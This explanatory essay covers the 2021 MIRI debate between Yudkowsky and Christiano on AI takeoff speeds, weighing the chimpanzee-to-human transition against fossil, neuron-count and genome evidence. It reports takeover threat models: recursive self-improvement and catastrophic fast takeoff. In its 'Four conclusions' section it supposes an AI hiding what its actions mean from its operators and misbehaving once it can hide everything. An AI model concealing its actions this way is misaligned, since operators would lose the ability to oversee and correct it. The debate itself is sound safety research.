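# The chimpanzee-to-human transition as an analogy for AI takeoff in the 2021 MIRI conversations

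## The 2021 conversations and the meaning of takeoff

Chimpanzees and humans last shared an ancestor roughly six to seven million years ago, and only the human line went on to build cities and nuclear power plants. In late 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI), argued over what this transition implies for AI. Yudkowsky took it as evidence about intelligence itself. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced a creature able to master nuclear physics, though none of its ancestors had ever needed to, and he thought AI could jump in the same way from minor systems to overwhelming ones, with little in between. Christiano thought the comparison ignores what evolution was selecting for. He argued that chimpanzees are poor at science because being good at it never helped their ancestors have more offspring. AI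 developers do select for usefulness, so he expected useful AI to arrive gradually.

### Who spoke, and when

The argument took place in chat rooms run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Christiano had recently started the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems doing what people intend. The other participants MIRI lists include Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work; Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute; Rohin Shah of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Ngo, who had moved from DeepMind to its rival OpenAI.

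The participants typed their conversations in several Discord channels. In a preface to the first transcript, between Ngo and Yudkowsky, the editors describe the series as a complete record of those channels, with typos fixed and a handful of confusing sentences repaired. Much of the record is therefore people's first attempts at a thought, which they sometimes take back, so single sentences deserve some charity. On 3 November, for example, Yudkowsky said that a new game-playing program looked like a flat refutation of Christiano's view, but by the end of the month he had conceded the point to Christiano.

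Six of the talks in the index that MIRI keeps deal at length with human evolution or with the pace of technical progress.

| Dates in 2021 | Main speakers | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 September | Yudkowsky, Christiano | Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds", section by section, then a live debate |
| 20–21 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Progress in chess and Go, AI that improves AI, brain size in human ancestors |
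| 21–22 September | Shulman, Yudkowsky | Extrapolating trends, the economic effects of AI |
| 22–24 September | Christiano, Cotra, Yudkowsky | Whether early prototypes have little impact |
| 23 September – 2 October | Many | Forecasting technology, differences in ability between individual people |
| 4 November | Christiano, Yudkowsky | The evolution of human intelligence |

The 14 September session set the terms of the debate. Yudkowsky spent more than four hours typing objections to the essay. Christiano joined him at 10:15 p.m., and they continued past midnight. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 22 November. The November exchange on human intelligence is part of a longer log that runs from 19 October to 27 November, and it was among the last posts published in the series. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced that the series was complete.

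### Two pictures of takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having overwhelming ones. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed measuring its speed by the growth of world economic output. A takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

In the 2021 chat Christiano put world growth at 3 to 4 per cent a year. At that rate, output takes about twenty years to double. Doubling it in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, and doubling it in one year requires 100 per cent. Even a slow takeoff therefore means several years of growth far beyond anything in modern economic history, so the word "slow" misleads almost everyone. Christiano stressed that on his view AI changes the world more, and sooner, than on the rival view. Yudkowsky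 objected that this was unfair, because "sooner" here means sooner relative to the day when superhuman AI comes within reach. People who expect a slow takeoff usually put that day further off, he said, so counting from 2021 they expect the big effects later.

The line between slow and fast takeoff is a convention, which Christiano set at a ratio of four to one because he believed that no past acceleration had been so abrupt. A reader then pointed to a reconstruction of early world output with two accelerations of that size, both around the agricultural revolution. Christiano admitted the error, though he doubted the underlying numbers.

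The distinction between slow and fast takeoff also depends on economic output, which may not track progress in the technology. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can replace human labour perfectly, so that world output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling comes when AI goes from 100 to 300 per cent of human output, since the total then goes from two units to four. Four years before that period began, AI output was one eighty-first of human output and the total was about 1.01 units. Output therefore grew by a factor of 1.98 over those four years, just short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires, so the takeoff is barely a fast one. If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year instead, the economy nearly triples in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow. If it grows fourfold,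 the economy grows by only half in those years, and the takeoff is fast. The technology improves at a constant rate in each case, without a jump, but the takeoff is classed as slow or fast depending on that rate.

A later definition avoids this trouble. Tom Davidson, in a report for Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff by capability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated that this would take about three years, and he too considered "slow" a misnomer. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* recounts this view and compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep.

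In the transcript of Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky wrote that his mainline expectation was for the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until, with no faster stage in between, "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". This technically meets Christiano's test for a fast takeoff if an AI's consumption of the solar system counts as economic output. Yudkowsky was happy to argue for a fast takeoff on those terms, but he thought they missed his point. In his view, world output combines so many activities, with so many bottlenecks, that a breakthrough in one hardly changes the total, and regulators hold back much of the rest. His favourite example was vaccines. He said that designing one already took only a day and that nearly all the remaining time went on getting permission to use it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would add almost nothing to output. On this view,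 AI might improve a great deal while growth stayed ordinary, until some system became capable enough to ignore the economy and its rules altogether.

Christiano found it odd to predict such an ending with no sign of it beforehand. He expected hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually trillions, to be invested in AI well before the end, and thought a year of 10 per cent world economic growth was very likely before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky did not rule out such growth, and was willing to say that if AI clearly caused it, it would look like Christiano's forecast coming true.

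The disagreement about output rests on another about recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. The participants call a very fast case "foom". In the 21 September conversation between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Cotra pressed both men on how long the final stage would last and found them closer than she had expected. Yudkowsky allowed anything from two hours to a couple of years, and Christiano's own guess was roughly a couple of years. They also agreed that an AI able to complete this stage in two years would come before one able to complete it in two hours, but they disagreed about how long the gap between the two would be, and whether it would clearly exceed two years. Christiano imagines asking how long any given AI system would need to improve itself, on its own, into something overwhelming. He guessed that the answer roughly halves every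 year. At that pace, a system that needs two years would arrive about thirteen years before one that needs two hours. The slower system would finish long before the faster one appeared, so the two-hour version would not come as a surprise. Yudkowsky instead expected a threshold, below which systems cannot do this at all and above which they do it quickly. His evidence was what happened to the hominids (the participants' word for species on the human line after the split from chimpanzees).

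The evolutionary example matters to the argument about takeoff because, if abilities can jump when a design changes only slightly, a precursor with most of the technology of a decisive system might not have most of its effect. In that case, we could not count on years of visible warning. Christiano was not certain of his own position, and in the comments below the November transcript he put the probability of a fast takeoff by his own test at about 30 per cent, and that of the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky describes at 10 to 20 per cent.

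### Natural selection as an optimiser

Both men describe evolution as a process that optimises, but they disagree about what exactly it optimises. Individuals in a population differ, their offspring inherit some of the differences, and some of those inherited differences affect how many offspring survive. Suppose one animal in a thousand carries a gene variant, and carriers leave 1 per cent more surviving offspring than the rest. In the simplest model, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1 per cent every generation. After about 700 generations, or about 17,000 years for a species with a generation of 25 years, half the population carries the variant. The same process, acting on many genes over a few million years, can produce a very different animal, although nobody designed it and no change was selected for what it would later make possible.

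Because natural selection has no foresight, a variant that would be very useful after ten more mutations spreads now only if it helps its present carriers, or by luck. A species also can't copy a useful trait from another species, as a company copies a competitor, so it has to evolve the trait independently, which is slow.

A selection target is what an optimising process rewards at a given time. Evolution's target is reproductive fitness, meaning surviving descendants. Which traits serve that target depends on the surroundings (thick fur helps in the cold and hurts in the heat), but evolution does not select for a trait that does nothing for survival or reproduction, however impressive an engineer might find it. AI development has targets at two levels. The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a network to improve a score on examples. At the higher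 level, developers decide which systems to keep and enlarge, and they mostly want something that people will find useful.

A process can also produce things that it never rewarded. Yudkowsky and Christiano agree on this but draw opposite conclusions from it. In September, Yudkowsky argued that selection for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting other humans produced brains that could, much later, build a nuclear plant. He concludes that some brain designs carry over to tasks far from the ones that shaped them. Christiano argues that evolution progresses smoothly on what it rewards, while other things can change abruptly, and that it did not reward technological power. His reply rests on the difference between evolution's target and that of AI developers.

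### The example before 2021

By 2021, Yudkowsky had been using the human case for thirteen years. In 2008 he debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected progress in AI to be gradual and to come from many separate advances, each useful in its own domain. The reference page *AI Takeoff* traces the chimpanzee comparison to "Hard Takeoff", one of Yudkowsky's posts from that period. In April 2013 he announced a long paper, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", in which he tried to use the history of hominid brains to set a lower limit on how much extra ability a given improvement in design can produce.

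In an essay published on his blog on 24 February 2018, Christiano replied to the evolutionary argument by saying that evolution was not optimising for usefulness, and this quickly became a standard reply. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* introduces human evolution as the evidence people usually give for sudden progress, and Christiano's answer as an interesting new development. Before the conversations began, Ngo had criticised the reply in his post *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, while calling it influential. Yet he reported having moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, and he observed that even Christiano's continuous version is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

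The two sides already knew each other's arguments well when the conversations began, which explains some of the impatience. Yudkowsky thought the essay repeated Hanson's abstract reasons for treating smooth progress as the default, and he believed that systems such as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had already shown Hanson wrong. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky's view had predicted the years 2015 to 2020 badly, and asked for bets.

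### One case

The essay had asked believers in fast takeoff for their best historical examples of a single missing ingredient that suddenly made everything work. Yudkowsky's list includes fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo. He deliberately listed humans and chimpanzees twice, because the other entries show only that some technologies arrive abruptly, and a sceptic can answer that AI will resemble solar panels or semiconductors instead. The human case bears directly on the dispute because it is the only known instance of general intelligence arising. That kind of intelligence can build a spaceship with a brain shaped by life on the savanna.

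When Christiano published the essay, he called the chimpanzee-to-human analogy the best argument for fast takeoff, although a weak one. In November he agreed that we can learn something about AI from evolution. He also granted that human evolution looks more like Yudkowsky's forecast than his own in how completely one species won.

Humans exist, so at least one path leads from an ape's brain to a general one without a long series of nearly human species prospering along the way. It is harder to tell how common such paths are or what caused the jump. Yudkowsky attributes it to how intelligence works, and Christiano to what evolution happened to reward. Both explanations fit the one event we have, and nobody can rerun the last seven million years with a different selection target to test them. The closest available substitute is to look at other animals with good or large brains, and Christiano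 and colleagues discussed birds, elephants and dinosaurs when Cotra asked whether humans had simply grown more brain.

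## How human brains differ from chimpanzee brains

On 21 September Cotra asked Yudkowsky how his view of AI would change if the chimpanzee-to-human transition had been mostly a matter of raw brain size. He replied that this would be "a pretty different world in a lot of ways". He said intelligence would be less frightening than he takes it to be if evolution had kept adding more of the same and getting predictably more of the same in return. Christiano guessed that size, or the number of neurons (nerve cells), was the main difference between chimpanzees and people. Fossils, cell counts and genomes all provide evidence about who is right, and several of the best measurements date from after the conversations.

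### Seven million years of skulls

Brains rarely fossilise, so palaeontologists measure the space inside the skull instead. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives the averages below, and an average of 405 ml for living chimpanzees.

| Species | Years before present | Mean volume | Skulls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* | about 7 million | 360–370 ml | 1 |
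| *Ardipithecus ramidus* | 4.5–4.3 million | 300–350 ml | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9–3.0 million | 446 ml | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 2–1.5 million | 609 ml | 6 |
| *Homo ergaster* | about 1.6 million | 825 ml | 4 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 1.3–0.1 million | 959 ml | 15 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* | 600,000–200,000 | 1,227 ml | 6 |
| Neanderthals | 175,000 or earlier to 40,000 | 1,415 ml | 25 |
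| *Homo sapiens*, late Pleistocene | before 12,000 | 1,499 ml | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens* | today | 1,330 ml | over 500 |

The oldest species on the human line had brains slightly smaller than a living chimpanzee's, so the chimpanzee is a fair stand-in for the common ancestor. Brain volume then grew by a factor of about 3.3, nearly all of it in the last two million years. Small-brained hominids were making stone tools before about 2.8 million years ago, and their brains did not grow afterwards. Two small-brained species lived much more recently, *Homo naledi* (about 510 ml) 300,000 years ago and *Homo floresiensis* (426 ml) 100,000 years ago.

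Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier studies into one series of 233 skulls. In this series, brains changed little between 3.2 and 2.0 million years ago, grew until 1.5 million years ago, changed little again until about 700,000 years ago, and then grew until the end of the last ice age. Some of the early growth came from bodies getting bigger. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, brain size became more independent of body weight only in the last 500,000 years.

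Specialists disagree about how smooth the growth phases were. Tattersall and colleagues think that most increases came with the arrival of a new species, and that at least three lineages, in Africa, Europe and Asia, grew larger brains independently. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*. They analysed 285 skulls, correcting for body mass, and repeated the analysis on a thousand alternative family trees to allow for uncertainty about ancestry. They found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in the later ones, while the appearance of new species explained none of the growth. Specialists disagree partly because there is no agreed way to sort the fossils into species. On all of these accounts, the tripling took more than a million years, or some 40,000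 generations.

Yudkowsky doubted the size explanation partly because he thinks evolution changes the size of organs quickly. If bigger brains alone had been an advantage, he argued, large dinosaurs should have evolved them first, since extra brain tissue would have been a smaller burden relative to their body size. Cotra asked how long the increase in brain size should have taken and whether anyone had calculated it, but he did not have a calculation available.

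Gingerich's figures allow a crude estimate of how fast hominid brains could have grown. He measures change in standard deviations, which describe how much individuals ordinarily vary. Populations in modern field studies typically shift by about 0.15 standard deviations per generation, and the rate estimated from hominid skulls is almost exactly the same. The whole increase over 3.2 million years came to about 13 standard deviations. If every generation had moved by 0.15 in the same direction, the increase would have taken under ninety generations, or a little over two thousand years. No real population could keep that up, because useful variants run short and a baby's head still has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Even so, the actual growth was more than a thousand times slower, so something held brains back almost all of the time. Cotra's suggestion that general intelligence gave most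 apes little advantage would explain this, as would Yudkowsky's suggestion that extra neurons brought little benefit until the design of the brain improved.

### Counting neurons

Brain volume alone misleads when the animals compared are not close relatives, because some groups pack their neurons far more densely than others. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel established this with a method that she and Roberto Lent published in 2005, in which researchers break preserved brain tissue down into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that belong to neurons, and count them in small samples. In MIRI's 2014 interview with her, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*, the interviewer sums up her conclusion that the human brain may simply be a linearly scaled-up primate brain. The human cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, holds about 19 per cent of the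 brain's neurons, much the same share as in other mammals, despite its reputation for being overdeveloped.

Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2007), in *Cellular scaling rules for primate brains*, found that primate brains gain mass roughly in proportion to their number of cells, while rodent brains gain mass much faster. Shulman, who brought this work into the conversations, said that brain mass grows as *N*^1.6 in rodents and *N*^1.1 in primates, where *N* is the number of neurons. If a rodent lineage and a primate lineage both started with 10-gram brains and evolved ten times as many neurons, the rodent brain would grow about 40-fold, to 400 grams, and the primate brain about 13-fold, to 126 grams. Among real animals, a capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has more than three times as many neurons in its cortex as a capybara's 76-gram brain.

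Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas and orangutans, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. If the same ratio holds for chimpanzees, the primate scaling rule predicts that a human brain should have about 3.3 (3^1.1) times the volume of a chimpanzee's. That is roughly 1,360 ml, close to the modern average of 1,330 ml. Under the rodent rule, the same number of neurons would need over 2,300 ml. An older argument for human uniqueness held that our brains are three times too big for a primate of our body size. It was based on comparison with gorillas and orangutans, which are at least as large as we are but have brains a third as big. Herculano-Houzel and Kaas (2011), in *Gorilla and Orangutan Brains Conform to the Primate Cellular Scaling Rules*, suggest that the great apes are the unusual ones, because they evolved such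 large bodies.

Thousands of papers repeat the estimate by Azevedo and colleagues (2009) that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, but the number is uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, notes that it is based on the brains of four men, which only narrow the average to between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got between 61 and 73 billion. Goriely finds no good explanation for the gap, and he warns that the scaling rules rest on equally small samples. If the estimate were off by a quarter, humans would still have more than twice as many neurons as a gorilla, but it would be hard to defend a claim that they fall exactly on the primate scaling line.

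Humans have more cortical neurons than elephants or minke whales, which answers much of the objection that larger-brained animals are not more intelligent than we are. Yudkowsky pressed the elephant example on Christiano several times. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human figure. But 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, which plays a large part in controlling movement, including that of the elephant's complicated trunk. That leaves about 6 billion in the rest of the brain, against some 16 billion in the human cortex alone. A minke whale's cortex has twice the mass of ours but only 3.2 billion neurons, according to *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, which replaces an earlier estimate of 12.8 billion.

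### What the genomes show

The familiar figure of a one or two per cent difference between human and chimpanzee DNA covers only single-letter differences where the two sequences line up. Whole stretches are also missing from one genome, repeated, or in a different place. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025) compares the first end-to-end genomes of several ape species and reports that between 12.5 and 27.3 per cent of an ape genome either fails to align with another or does not match it one to one. Gaps affect five to fifteen times as much sequence as single-letter changes do. The paper also estimates that humans and chimpanzees split 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, which is hard to reconcile with placing the seven-million-year-old *Sahelanthropus* on the human lineage.

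Neither percentage measures how much the brain changed. Many of the unmatched stretches are repetitive DNA near the middles and ends of chromosomes, and some of the mismatch arises because repeats are hard to align. Changing one letter in a genetic switch that controls growth may have a large effect, even though changing a million letters in these repeats may have none. However, the regions that differ most also include many duplicated genes, and duplication is one way a lineage gains genes that its relatives lack.

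Some of these genes seem to affect the growth of the cortex. *The case for DUF1220 domain dosage* (2014) proposes that extra copies of the DNA encoding DUF1220, a protein segment, drove the increase in neurons during the evolution of monkeys, apes and above all humans. The evidence for this is largely correlational. Experiments have tested another gene, ARHGAP11B, more directly. It arose as a partial copy of an older gene after the human line split from the chimpanzee line, and no other living species has it. In 2015 Wieland Huttner's laboratory in Dresden switched it on in mouse embryos. The cells that give rise to cortical neurons multiplied, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. In 2020 the laboratory and colleagues in Japan put the gene into marmosets, small monkeys whose cortex is also nearly smooth, and the foetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex.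 The researchers ended the pregnancies before birth, so nobody knows whether the gene would have made the marmosets more intelligent.

So a single new gene can enlarge a cortex built on the existing plan. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* similarly attributes the size and structure of the whole human brain mainly to the fast growth of the foetal brain continuing into early infancy, after changes in how a few regulating genes work. If that is right, the genetic change was small in the sense that matters to Yudkowsky's inference about AI, regardless of how many letters differ between the two genomes.

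### Was it a new design?

There are three main explanations for how this change produced such a different animal. Humans may have a new brain architecture, meaning new kinds of parts or new ways of connecting them. They may have the ape architecture with more neurons. Or the brain may be much the same but learn for longer. All three can be partly true, and the participants weighted them differently.

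Yudkowsky put most weight on architecture. In his view, brains had to evolve the equivalents of the design tricks that make modern neural networks work before extra neurons became useful enough for hominids to keep adding them. He also expected many gene variants affecting brain circuits to have spread while hominid brains were expanding, and said he would give finding such evidence much higher priority if it could change minds. Cotra noted that his arguments were about an improvement somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, and asked whether he had any for one between chimpanzees and humans. He answered that his model does not require it in the same way. Because natural selection is fairly smooth, he expected about 95 per cent of whatever hominids had and dinosaurs lacked to have been present already in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees.

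This brings him close to Christiano, who argued that chimpanzees are about as clever as non-human animals get, and that it would be an odd coincidence if the cause of their exceptional ability had nothing to do with the cause of ours. Christiano was willing to accept one real design change between humans and an ancestor with a brain a third the size of ours, if Yudkowsky accepted about ten such changes earlier. Each would be about as important as the switch in AI from LSTM networks to transformers (the design behind today's language models). Yudkowsky asked what would follow if there were 27 recent changes and 243 older ones. Christiano thought 27 implausible, and Yudkowsky said he was again unsure where they actually disagreed.

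The anatomy mostly favours Christiano. *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, a review, reports few differences in kind between human brains and those of other primates, and even the regions people use for language have counterparts in other primates. Yudkowsky's best anatomical evidence was that the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, had expanded twice as fast as the rest. An old estimate by Korbinian Brodmann, repeated in *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, supports him. It puts the prefrontal region at nearly 30 per cent of the human neocortex (the bulk of the cortex) and 17 per cent of the chimpanzee's. If the whole neocortex tripled, the prefrontal part grew about fivefold and the remainder about two and a half times.

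However, *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) describes a 2016 paper by Mariana Gabi and colleagues that found no relative expansion in the number of prefrontal neurons in human evolution. This removes the simplest version of the claim that the brain's design changed, but more area without a larger share of the neurons could still mean richer connections.

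Average human brain volume has fallen by about a tenth since the late Pleistocene, while people were taking over the planet. This may also suggest that brain design mattered. Tattersall and colleagues think that our ancestors had begun to think in symbols, which gives better results with less tissue, and that this became possible because the brain had been reorganised when *Homo sapiens* first appeared. This is a guess, as they have no soft tissue to support it, but such a reorganisation is the kind of event one would expect from Yudkowsky's account.

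### Shulman's case for more neurons and more learning

Shulman joined the discussion that evening and argued for the importance of scale. He first addressed the objection that elephants can support far more neurons than apes, so if neurons were enough, some elephant lineage should have become as intelligent as ours. Part of his answer was that intelligence is less useful to an elephant. Among people, the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors and about 0.2 for simple manual jobs. For an animal that has no hands and grazes all day, the correlation might be 0.1 or 0.05, which would reduce the evolutionary benefit of intelligence by a factor of four to ten.

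Shulman recognized that this is not enough. An elephant weighs about forty times as much as a human. Energy use rises with roughly the three-quarter power of body mass, so the elephant's energy budget is about sixteen times ours, and the same number of extra neurons would use a sixteenth as large a share of it. Even if those neurons were ten times less useful to the elephant, it should still gain more from them than a human would, relative to the share of energy they use.

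Shulman therefore looked for an innovation that primates and birds have and elephants lack, and identified the dense packing of neurons, which he called hardware. Dense packing fits more neurons into a given brain mass, and the shorter distances let signals cross the brain sooner, so a primate may think faster than an elephant with a similar number of neurons. It does not obviously reduce the energy each neuron uses. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* argues that each neuron uses about the same amount of energy in every species, and that this alone explains why the human brain, at 2 per cent of body weight, uses 20 per cent of the body's energy. So dense packing helps to explain why primates had a better starting point than elephants, but tripling the number of neurons still tripled the energy they used.

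Shulman's other evidence came from differences between people. Brain volume correlates with cognitive scores at about 0.3 to 0.4 after correction for test error. Christiano had used a similar figure that afternoon to check roughly whether brain size could explain the gap between the species. He estimated that extrapolating the human trend down to a chimpanzee's brain size lowers cognitive scores by about four standard deviations, to the equivalent of a human IQ of 40. If one standard deviation of human brain volume is about a tenth, as Gingerich assumes, a chimpanzee's brain is about twelve standard deviations below ours, and multiplying by 0.3 to 0.4 gives a drop of 3.6 to 4.8, consistent with his estimate. Christiano had expected chimpanzees to be far stupider than a scaled-down human, and took the scale explanation more seriously when the estimate did not show this.

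Yudkowsky objected that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains, not small healthy ones, so the comparison may mean little. In *When larger brains do not have more neurons*, Herculano-Houzel, Messeder and colleagues (2015) found that larger brains do not have more neurons among individual mice, though they do across species. Goriely also saw no relation between brain mass and neuron number in the five women, a very small sample. If the same holds for people in general, the correlation between brain size and test scores comes from something other than neuron count, and extending it to a species with a third of our neurons is speculative.

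Shulman claimed little for the correlation. Squaring it shows that brain volume accounts for only about 9 to 16 per cent of the variation in scores, and he put the corresponding genetic correlation at 0.24, so most of the variation has other causes. He suggested that these may include harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, as well as differences in curiosity, in willingness to follow a long chain of thought, and in the length of childhood, and so in the time available for learning. He compared these factors, together with brain volume, to what machine-learning researchers find matters for their systems, namely the model's size, how much experience it gets and what it is rewarded for. He leaned towards this picture but called it "not cleanly and conclusively shown". Later that evening he told Yudkowsky that he had once had the same evolutionary worry, and that the explanations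 he had looked into were still not fully satisfying. He wanted finer data on the genetic differences unrelated to brain volume.

Shulman's evidence for longer learning is weaker than his evidence for scale, because he infers it from what brain volume doesn't explain. Experiments comparing young children with apes test it more directly, and they are best discussed with language and culture.

### What each explanation would mean for AI

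If the human brain has a new architecture, AI may be missing an idea. Companies could then spend years enlarging their systems for disappointing returns, until someone found the idea and the systems improved quickly on existing computers. Past growth in computing power would be a poor guide to when this would happen. Yudkowsky said that if GPT-type language models stopped improving with size and needed a new design to go much further, this would count in his favour by making it likelier that humans differ in kind from their common ancestor with chimpanzees.

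By the next day, Yudkowsky had agreed that the important innovation in brains probably came well before the split with chimpanzees, and Cotra asked why the matching idea in AI should then still lie in the future. It might be the invention of neural networks, or of backpropagation, the procedure that works out how each connection in a network should change during training. Both were decades old. Yudkowsky's next message addressed other questions of hers but not this one. This leaves a serious gap in his case, because an early innovation followed by a long period of growth is Christiano's account of both apes and AI.

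If scale is what matters, ability should grow with computing power, and forecasters can extend the trend to predict future ability. Shulman relied on scaling laws, which describe how a network's errors fall as its size, data and computing power increase. He said these laws had held over eight or nine factors of ten, so he was confident they would hold for the next couple but not for ten more.

But a predictable trend can still be fast. Evolution took over a million years to triple the number of neurons, whereas a company can triple its computing budget in one decision. Yudkowsky, speaking the same day, put the cost of training GPT-3 at 12 million dollars and read Christiano's view as implying that somebody would spend 120 million on its successor. If a threefold increase is all that separates a chimpanzee from a nuclear physicist, one such step might produce a gain that large. Nobody has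 shown that tripling neurons corresponds to tripling dollars. Still, the scale explanation fits the gradual progress Christiano expects only if tripling the brain produced a modest gain in raw ability, and something else turned that gain into technology.

Humans' longer learning period is the difference that most clearly supports a gradual takeoff. A child learns over many years, but a developer can give an AI system the equivalent of many lifetimes of text or practice in a single training run. Shulman expected such systems to make up for weaker general intelligence with "huge experience", and so earn a great deal of money before they matched people. He also thought the end would come less than a year after AI reached human level.

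## Yudkowsky's argument from human evolution

Yudkowsky's argument starts from how small the change to the ape brain looks compared with its results, whether extra neurons or better wiring made the difference. He never set the argument out as a list, and most of it appears in asides to other complaints about Christiano's essay, in the comments he typed on 14 September. Its steps, put in order, are as follows.

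1. Chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain technology that humans have.
2. Chimpanzees have nowhere near 10 per cent of humanity's effect on the world.
3. Natural selection changes a species by adding genes, and it did not add very many on the way to humans.
4. Selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The same brains later built nuclear plants, with the help of inventions such as writing and science that required no new brain tissue.
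5. So a small change to the design of a mind can greatly widen the range of things it can do.

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Building a nuclear plant takes physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else that none of our ancestors needed. Separate brain machinery for each subject would require a great many genes, and selection could not have added them for skills that nobody was using. The same machinery must therefore serve all of these subjects. In his conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky describes a space of possible minds in which similar designs lie close together, and says that in some places you "move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

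### Four conclusions

The safest conclusion is that a general mind is possible, and that at least one is close to a much less general mind. Human achievements show that a general mind is possible (step 4), and the claim about closeness also depends on steps 1 and 3. Neither claim depends on the small impact of chimpanzees. The conclusion leaves open which minds AI developers will build first. Yudkowsky allowed that they might build something quite unlike a human, and that it might be around for a few years, but he thought this would not make human-like generality any less possible.

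Christiano's essay says that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky answers that a precursor with 95 per cent of the technology need not have even 10 per cent of the impact. This reply needs only steps 1 and 2, because a single counterexample refutes a rule. He also offered Amazon and Bitcoin as counterexamples. He knew of no company that had 95 per cent of Jeff Bezos's ideas and was now worth a tenth of Amazon, and of no cryptocurrency that appeared a year before Bitcoin with nearly the same ideas and carried a tenth of the transactions.

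He also described how the rule could fail for AI in particular, with a small gain in ability changing behaviour completely. An AI that could hide 95 per cent of what its actions mean from the people running it would behave well because it would otherwise get caught, while a slightly better one that could hide everything would misbehave.

Such cases are exceptions to the rule, but they don't show how often it holds. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), Ngo gave a reason to expect AI to follow it more closely than hominids did. People will do whatever AI systems can't, so a system with most of the abilities a job requires can be useful. Hominids had no other intelligent species to fill in for them. Yudkowsky agreed that industries would grow up around people plus one thing AI did well, but he expected the businesses involved to take their profits and attempt nothing more ambitious.

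The claim that AI could cross such a threshold quickly depends on all five steps, plus an assumption about time. The human transition was slow in years, since brains took more than a million years to triple in size, but Yudkowsky measures it against the pace of evolution. He says that over the last 10,000 years, a very short time in evolutionary terms, people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being just able to build AI systems. He translates this into about a month of AI research, without showing how. One possible calculation uses proportions. The 10,000 years are about a six-hundredth of the time since the split from chimpanzees, and a six-hundredth of the 65 years between the founding of AI as a field in 1956 and the conversations is about forty days. But there is no particular reason why the two processes should keep the same proportions. Brains also changed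 little in those 10,000 years, so the speed of that period is poor evidence about what a change of brain design can do.

Finally, Yudkowsky concludes that one developer could end up far ahead of the rest. This requires that the crossing be quick and that the leader's advances not reach its rivals. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares species with national economies. China was growing at about 8 per cent a year and Australia at about 3, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. Chimpanzees fell further and further behind because hominid genes never entered their gene pool.

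AI companies resemble countries more than species in this respect, because they read each other's papers and hire each other's staff. Yudkowsky therefore relies mostly on the history of technology for this conclusion. In 2021 he cited DeepMind's lead over other laboratories and the chipmaker TSMC's lead over competitors that were investing billions. He also borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a "secret", something knowable that few people have noticed. If the route to powerful AI is a secret, one group could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Christiano expected the decisive system to come from an industry with trillions of dollars of past research behind it, where nobody could pull ahead like that. Yudkowsky could imagine this too, but thought it fit the history of technology less well.

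### The core of generality

Yudkowsky thinks that humans have a particular mechanism, which he calls the core of generality, that once assembled works on problems it was never trained or selected for. He described it loosely as a core of overlapping abilities that were trained on handaxes and on outwitting other monkeys but carry over to building spaceships. He once suggested, only as an illustration, that chimpanzees already have senses they can direct in imagination, a store of concepts, and memories of past events and practised skills. Adding some capacity for reflection, or thinking about one's own thinking, might turn that collection into a human mind.

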